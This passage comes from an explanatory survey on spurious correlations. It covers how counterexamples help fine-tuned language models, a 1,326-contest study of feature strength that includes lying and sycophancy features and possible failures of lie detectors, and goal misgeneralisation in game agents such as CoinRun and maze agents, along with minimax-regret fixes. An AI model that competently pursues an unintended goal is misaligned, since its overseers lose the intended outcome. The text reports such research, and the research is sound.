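These are averages over tasks that differed considerably. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but relied strongly on capital letters. For the irregular verbs and capital letters, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

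Even after little pretraining, most of the models could learn the grammatical features well when no surface feature competed with them. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that further pretraining mainly strengthened the models' preference for these features, since the models could already represent them. This fits the results on extractability if further pretraining also made the features easier to learn from a few examples, which a test of final accuracy would not reveal.

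Ordinary datasets often already contain a few counterexamples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines their role. In 727 of the 393,000 sentence pairs in MNLI, fewer than 0.2%, the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. After training on MNLI, BERT reached 62.5% on HANS, a test set of pairs with high word overlap, and the largest version of RoBERTa reached 77.1%. The same BERT network without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than chance.

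The pretrained models learned from the few counterexamples in MNLI. Tu and colleagues took the pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first and removed those with the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models dropped to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm.

A harder pattern needed more examples. The task was to tell whether two questions meant the same thing, and the collection of question pairs included 247 with the same words in a different order and different meanings. On a test set of similar pairs, no pretrained model scored above 43%. When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on challenging pairs, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but the models struggled to reach 90% on the reordered questions even with almost 12,000 training examples.

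BERT's accuracy on the whole MNLI validation set stopped improving after about 5 epochs, but its accuracy on counterexamples kept rising until about epoch 10. The best runs with oversampling on Waterbirds stopped after 3 epochs, possibly because resampling can make a network memorise the rare examples earlier. In both cases, average accuracy was a poor guide to when to stop training.

### Feature strength in 1,326 contests

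In August 2026 a researcher published a much larger comparison of features, using a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. In each test, two features always occurred together in the training data. For example, one class was computer code with Spanish text and the other was English prose. The classifier then had to label Spanish prose and English code, and it labeled them by language. The study's 37 features formed 663 usable pairs, and each pair could be matched in two ways (Spanish with code, or Spanish with prose), making 1,326 tests.

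The researcher scored each contest by the log-odds that the classifier gave to one feature over the other, averaged over the two combinations it had not seen in training. A single number for each feature, its strength S, predicts these scores well:

score of feature i against feature j ≈ Sᵢ − Sⱼ

The formula works in a similar way to chess ratings. Using strengths estimated from all the other pairs, it predicted the correct winner for 92.4% of pairs when the whole model was fine-tuned, and for 96.5% with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

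The language of a text and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training passages in one class were emotional and false, and those in the other were neutral and true. The classifier then put a neutral but entirely false passage, about clockwork engines under the Atlantic that cause the tides, in the same class as the true ones, with odds of about 270 to 1. A detector for lies could therefore fail if the lies in its training data also share a style. The safety features were stronger in a model with 27 billion weights, but only harmful advice was much stronger.

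The main experiments contain no counterexamples. They show which feature a model relies on when both predict the label equally well, but not how many counterexamples would reverse the result. An appendix adds counterexamples, labelled by the weaker feature, and reports that their number mattered but their share of the data did not. If this holds more widely, it would answer the question that Jha and colleagues left open. It would also limit what resampling can do, since drawing the same examples more often raises their share without adding new ones. But the appendix doesn't report how many counterexamples each pair of features needed, and the researcher did not test resampling.

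Another experiment in the appendix adds all the examples of one kind of counterexample, such as Spanish prose, to the training data and tests the classifier on the other kind, English code. This worked for 69% of the 663 pairs. It usually failed when the gap in strength was above about 12.7, and most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. The pretrained model often generalised from one kind of counterexample to the other, which the networks of Jha and colleagues could not do for their hardest features.

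Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped in most of the fine-tuning contests, including many where the model had favored the competing feature. It made little difference to the probes.

AI systems ran most of the experiments, and the researcher did not review the code in detail. Language models also wrote and labelled most of the passages, with only spot checks by a human. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall account was correct at about 80%. Strength was less useful when features were closely matched, and about 40% of the fine-tuning runs on such features ended with a classifier that gave the same answer to almost everything.

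The ranking was similar when the researcher trained on preferences between answers instead of labels. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, found larger differences between training methods. They compared spurious correlations of 10% and 90% in mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. The stronger correlation often, but not always, made models worse. Training on preferences was relatively robust in mathematics, while training on example answers did better in complex tasks with a lot of context.

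### When the spurious feature is needed

In the examples so far, the correct rule does not depend on the spurious feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that this is often untrue for language. The name of a film's director should not affect whether a review counts as positive, but a model that ignored the word "not" could not understand the review.

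They distinguish these cases by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature, given an example that has both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, given an example that has neither.

A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency for the label. The word "not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, because deleting it can completely change a sentence's meaning, but its presence alone does not determine the label. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious because neither is sufficient, but only the name is irrelevant to the label.

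The word "not" is a cause of the label. Randomizing whether it appears would not remove its effect on the label, so the word and the label could remain dependent even in perfect interventional data. Forcing them to be independent changes a real feature of the language along with any bias in how people collected the data.

Joshi and colleagues tested balancing on an irrelevant feature and a necessary one, using sentence pairs from MNLI. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some pairs. The necessary one was word overlap, since changing a shared word often changes whether the second sentence follows from the first. They grouped the pairs by each feature, balanced the labels within each group, and trained RoBERTa on one group at a time. In the "!!" test, the model did about equally well on pairs with and without the punctuation. But after training on pairs with high overlap, it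 did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. Such pairs may require different knowledge, such as that the north of Canada is cold, which balancing does not provide.

Deleting the feature from the model's representation was worse. Removing information about "!!" had little effect on accuracy, but removing information about word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the rare group.

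However, a model can still use a feature after balancing, which only removes the benefit of using that feature by itself. In another experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the label of a number sequence is 1 if either the first two numbers are equal or the sequence contains a 2, but not both. When each condition is true half of the time, independently of the other, the presence of a 2 alone gives no information about the label, but a model cannot determine the label without it. Networks trained on such data still clearly represented whether a 2 was present.

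The results on real sentences are similar. Joshi and colleagues measured how many times shorter the description of a feature becomes given the model's representation. Subsampling to balance the data made the irrelevant feature, "!!", harder to extract, reducing this ratio from 47.6 to 10.2. It preserved the necessary feature, word overlap, whose ratio was 3.5 before and 3.6 after. The objection is therefore stronger against methods that erase a feature than against resampling.

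Joshi and colleagues also give a reason balancing can help with necessary features. Positive reviews that contain a negation are rare, and many of them use difficult constructions such as double negation. Giving these reviews more weight helps the model learn the constructions, but only if there are enough different examples.

Balancing still biases the model's predictions if the feature and label really are related in use. Suppose that 70% of sentence pairs with a negation are contradictions in use, but balancing makes this 50% in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the model's log-odds for a contradiction will be too low by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whenever it sees a negation. This matters little when the rest of the pair is strong evidence for one label, but it can change the answer in doubtful cases. If the proportion in use is known and stable, one can add the 0.85 back after training.

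Some researchers would accept this drawback. Joshi and colleagues cite Matt Gardner and others, who treat every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious because they think a model should not draw conclusions from one word. Joshi and colleagues reply that if a word affects the meaning, the examples containing it need not be split evenly between labels. They also cite Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky's argument that balancing the labels for one word can unbalance them for others.

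Necessary features also make robustness harder to measure. To change the label while keeping the word overlap high, a test writer has to change something else, and the model may fail because of that change. On pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first, RoBERTa was right 93.6% of the time on MNLI but only 56.2% on HANS. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passive sentences. A low score on HANS may therefore mean that a model has not learned these constructions, even if it no longer relies on word overlap alone.

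## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

In a video game, reliance on the wrong feature is easier to distinguish from a lack of skill than it is in a language task, because one can watch where the agent goes. An agent may dodge every obstacle on its way to the wrong place, so a lack of skill does not explain its failure.

Game-playing programs, called agents, are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and has its policy (the rule that selects its next action) adjusted to collect more reward. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The reward is correct, but both goals earned it equally well in training. "Goal" here describes only behaviour. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues,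 2021) attributes a goal to an agent when this helps predict its actions, whether or not the network represents that goal explicitly.

### Going right or getting the coin

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

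During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so agents earn the same reward whether they learn to go right or to get the coin. The coin is the core feature, and the right end is the spurious one. Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

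Placing the coin at random intervenes on its position, which then no longer depends on where the level ends. Unlike an edited photograph, the altered level has no traces of editing, because the game draws the coin the same way wherever it is.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022), a revised version of the paper, reports the same behaviour across ten random seeds and looks more closely at what the agents had learned. Each agent has an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the wall. If the actor had sought the positions its critic rated highest, the character would have stayed near the wall, but it kept going right all 114 times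 it reached the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value reaching the wall, so one agent can rely on two different spurious features.

### Random coins in a few per cent of levels

To find out how many altered levels it takes to correct this, Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The plot in the 2022 version extends to 20%. They tested every agent on levels in which the coin was always in a random place, and distinguished two kinds of failure:

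- In a failure of skill, the character dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- In a failure of goal, the character misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

Both versions show the failure rates only in a plot. Goal failures were most common when no training levels had a random coin. When 2% of levels had one, the failure rate fell to roughly a third of that, and it fell further as the share increased. If the agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

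In the 2021 results, agents failed more often from lack of skill as they pursued the wrong goal less often. This may be because fetching a coin from an awkward place is harder than running to the right. The 2022 version instead measures skill on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end.

Even a policy that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin slightly less often than this, so it had at least some effect on their behavior.

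In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that an agent trained without randomly placed coins got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping. They think the difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The two teams used different baselines, so their failure rates are not directly comparable, but both sets of results show that a high score is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin.

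### How behaviour changes the data

A supervised model trains on data collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions determine which situations it encounters, so the same levels can provide different training data for different agents.

An agent that has learned to run right will hit the coin by accident in more than half of the levels with randomly placed coins, according to Armstrong and colleagues' figures. Those levels reward it for running right, so they do little to correct the policy. Interventional examples in which A and B happen to agree have the same limitation.

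In the other levels, the agent reaches the end without a reward and the level continues until time runs out. The extra steps can give these informative levels more weight without any resampling. Suppose 2% of levels have a random coin, the agent misses 45% of those coins, and an ordinary level takes 100 steps. Levels with a missed coin are 0.9% of all levels, but if each lasts the full 1,000 steps, they supply about 8% of the training steps. Most of those steps show only that reaching the right end brings no reward, and the agent has to go back and touch the coin to learn what does.

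An agent may also need to become skilful before it meets the situations that would correct its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a game in which apples give a reward, collisions with monsters carry a penalty, and shields destroy monsters, so shields are useful only while there are monsters. A trained agent often destroys all the monsters, but this takes more than 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step games hardly ever sees a world without them. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

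In another of their games, the agent earns rewards by cutting down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. An untrained agent cuts so few trees that getting better at cutting always earns it more reward. The agent therefore learned to cut as many as it could, and usually cut down the whole forest. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. The agent could learn from the data its mistake produced only because trees could still grow back after the last one was gone. When the researchers removed this regrowth, the agent still destroyed the forest and could not recover.

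### Number of altered levels and variety

Shah, Varma and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment, varying the range of coin positions instead of the share of altered levels. When they placed the coin uniformly within the rightmost 20% of every training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. An agent trained with the coin always at the end scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so it was presumably getting coins only by accident. Their *coinrun videos* show this agent dodging monsters and obstacles until it reaches the end of the level, then waiting there until time runs out.

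The two CoinRun experiments therefore corrected the same goal in different ways. In the earlier one, the coin could be anywhere in the level, but only in a small share of levels. In the later one, the coin was displaced in almost every level, but it was always in the last fifth. The interventional share describes the earlier experiment well. In the later one, that share is close to 100% and doesn't capture the important limit, which is how far the intervention can move the coin.

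Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, making the region larger in each training run. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it continued to use location as a cue until the region was quite large.

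The layout of the two games may explain the difference. In CoinRun, every route starts on the left and leads right, so a rule such as "go right until there is a coin, then get it" works wherever the coin is. In the maze, the corresponding rule, "go to the corner, then look for the cheese", works when the cheese is near the corner but otherwise sends the mouse the wrong way. A narrow intervention can leave such mixed rules intact, and repeating the same levels more often would not expose them.

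### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much smaller shares than 2%. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly in it and still do badly on the right one. Their training mix is

(1 − α) · non-distinguishing levels + α · distinguishing levels

so α plays the same role as the interventional share β. They varied it from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

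The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid:

- In the corner maze, the mouse has to find the cheese. In non-distinguishing levels the cheese is in the top left corner, and in distinguishing ones it can be anywhere.
- In the dish maze, the cheese lies on a dish in non-distinguishing levels, while in distinguishing ones the two are placed independently. Reaching the dish ends the game, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets nothing.
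- In the key maze, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only the chests bring a reward. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it usually pays to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all wastes time.

Ordinary training draws every new level from the same fixed mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can leave an agent with the wrong goal if α, the share of distinguishing levels, is small. Suppose the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal can be perfect on the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, it may therefore stop at the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε. The proof shows only that this can happen, and whether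 it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

### Regret

If one knew which levels were distinguishing, one could simply generate more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume this. They use regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent actually gets:

regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is a level, and V is the expected return. A reward after t steps is multiplied by 0.999^(t − 1), so faster solutions have a higher return. If the shortest path to the cheese is 20 steps, the best return is about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the empty corner and stays there has a return of zero, so its regret is about 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse can have zero regret.

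Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. An algorithm called the adversary selects levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent pursues the wrong goal, distinguishing levels have high regret and the adversary selects them often. Once the agent can solve them, their regret falls and the adversary selects other levels instead. The method thus resamples the training data with weights that change during training. It needs an estimate of regret but, unlike source balancing, no record of which examples are interventional.

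Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the optimisation succeeds. A policy that can see the whole level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret down to ε or less, the agent's average regret is also at most ε on any mix of levels, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, because some regret may then be unavoidable.

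GroupDRO is based on a similar idea, but it selects the group with the highest loss, and a group's loss can be high simply because the group is hard. The corresponding method in a game selects the levels with the lowest return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner and key mazes, and the agents did poorly even on non-distinguishing levels. In most runs in the corner maze, about 80% of the selected levels had no path from the mouse to the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing levels. Every policy gets zero return in such a level, so the agent can learn nothing from it. The regret is also zero, so an adversary with accurate regret estimates ignores these levels.

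### Replaying and editing levels

The first adaptive method, robust prioritised level replay (PLR), keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between two steps:

1. It generates new levels from the training mix, lets the agent play them without learning, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret.
2. It draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them, and updates the regret estimates.

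The second method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the levels it has just used for training and keeps those with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls, the mouse or, in the key maze, individual keys and chests, but they could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could therefore make many similar levels from one distinguishing level, but it had to find that first level in the training mix.

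The training settings give a rough estimate of how many distinguishing levels each method had available in the corner and dish mazes. The agents trained for 200 million steps, in batches of 256 games with 128 steps each. If each game used a different level, ordinary training used about 1.6 million levels, of which about 15,600 were distinguishing at α = 1% and about 16 at α = 0.001%. PLR generated two batches of levels for each batch it trained on, so it would have found about twice as many distinguishing levels. At α = 1%, that is about five per training batch, enough to fill the buffer after about 800 of the 6,100 training batches. At α = 0.001%, it is only about 31 in the whole run.

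The adaptive methods also took about twice as long to run, because the agent has to play levels just to estimate its regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps for learning.

There were two ways of estimating regret. The practical method takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracts its latest average return. The exact method uses a separate program to solve each maze, which is possible only in simple games.

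### Where each method failed

The results appear as plots, so the thresholds are approximate:

| Maze | Ordinary training | Adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Wrong goal until α reached about 10% | All robust at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Dish | Robust from about 1% | Robust at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys | Wrong goal until α reached about 10% | ACCEL robust at every share above zero with exact regret, but worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

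Agents that scored low on distinguishing levels were competent but pursued the wrong goal. They still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and in the corner and dish mazes they reliably reached the corner or the dish.

In the corner maze, ordinary training failed at α = 1% even though it included 15,600 different distinguishing levels. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, since ordinary training constantly draws new levels. The distinguishing levels were apparently too rare to have much influence on the policy. Resampling can solve this problem, and all the adaptive methods did so at α = 1%.

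Longer training helped only a little. In the dish maze, ordinary training at α = 0.1% gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, ordinary training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adaptive methods were after 200 million.

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, including 0.001%. At that share, by the calculation above, the training mix would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels in the corner and dish mazes. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust adaptive method. It can replay rare levels but cannot make new ones, so it selected a smaller share of distinguishing levels as α fell.

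Adaptive resampling can go wrong, as it did in the key maze when ACCEL used estimated regret. ACCEL did not favour distinguishing levels and did worse than ordinary training. The estimate depends on the best return the agent has achieved so far. In a level with only three chests, the agent is unlikely to open them quickly by chance, so its best return and the estimated regret are both too low. The agent then appears to have little left to learn from the level. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by producing more of the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured.

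Replaying levels doesn't help if the training mix contains no distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal, even at α = 0. It goes beyond resampling because the edits are new interventions. Someone must also include the relevant change among the possible edits, though they may not know which goals it will separate.

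### Cheese positions and the strength of the cue

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested one agent from each training setup in the corner maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. Higher values of α and more advanced methods made the agents robust to more positions, but some agents still had blind spots. ACCEL's main edits may contribute to these, because they change the walls and the starting point but never the position of the cheese. Thousands of levels edited this way from sixteen originals would have at most sixteen different cheese positions.

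In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a square region around the corner, and the agents were then tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Some of the adaptive methods learned the right goal in some cases, but ordinary training did poorly for every size of region. More varied cheese positions did not help when the levels containing them had too little weight in training. In Shah, Varma and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, by contrast, almost every level had a displaced coin, so even a narrow range of positions could strongly influence training.

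The strength of the spurious cue also affected how often ordinary training produced the wrong goal. In the dish maze, the agent sees the level as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The cheese had one grid, while the dish had six identical grids, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers gave the dish only one grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares of distinguishing levels. Adding more grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the adaptive methods. The number of distinguishing levels was the same in each case, so no single value of α is enough for every task. Feature strength had a similar effect in language models.

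### When the reward is missing

All these methods assume that the agent gets the correct reward in distinguishing levels. But the reward may be least reliable in unusual situations. A designer who overlooked a case when building the training levels may also have overlooked it when defining the reward. Selecting distinguishing levels more often would then strengthen the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

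Armstrong and colleagues first trained their ACE agent on ordinary CoinRun levels. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the ordinary levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at a typical image for each.

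After another 100,000 steps of training with the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, without the human choice, got the coin in 65.42%. A single human judgement replaced the reward signal in the altered levels, but the agent still needed those levels to reveal that there were two possible goals. ACE is proprietary, and the paper tests it only on CoinRun, where there were only two goals to choose between.
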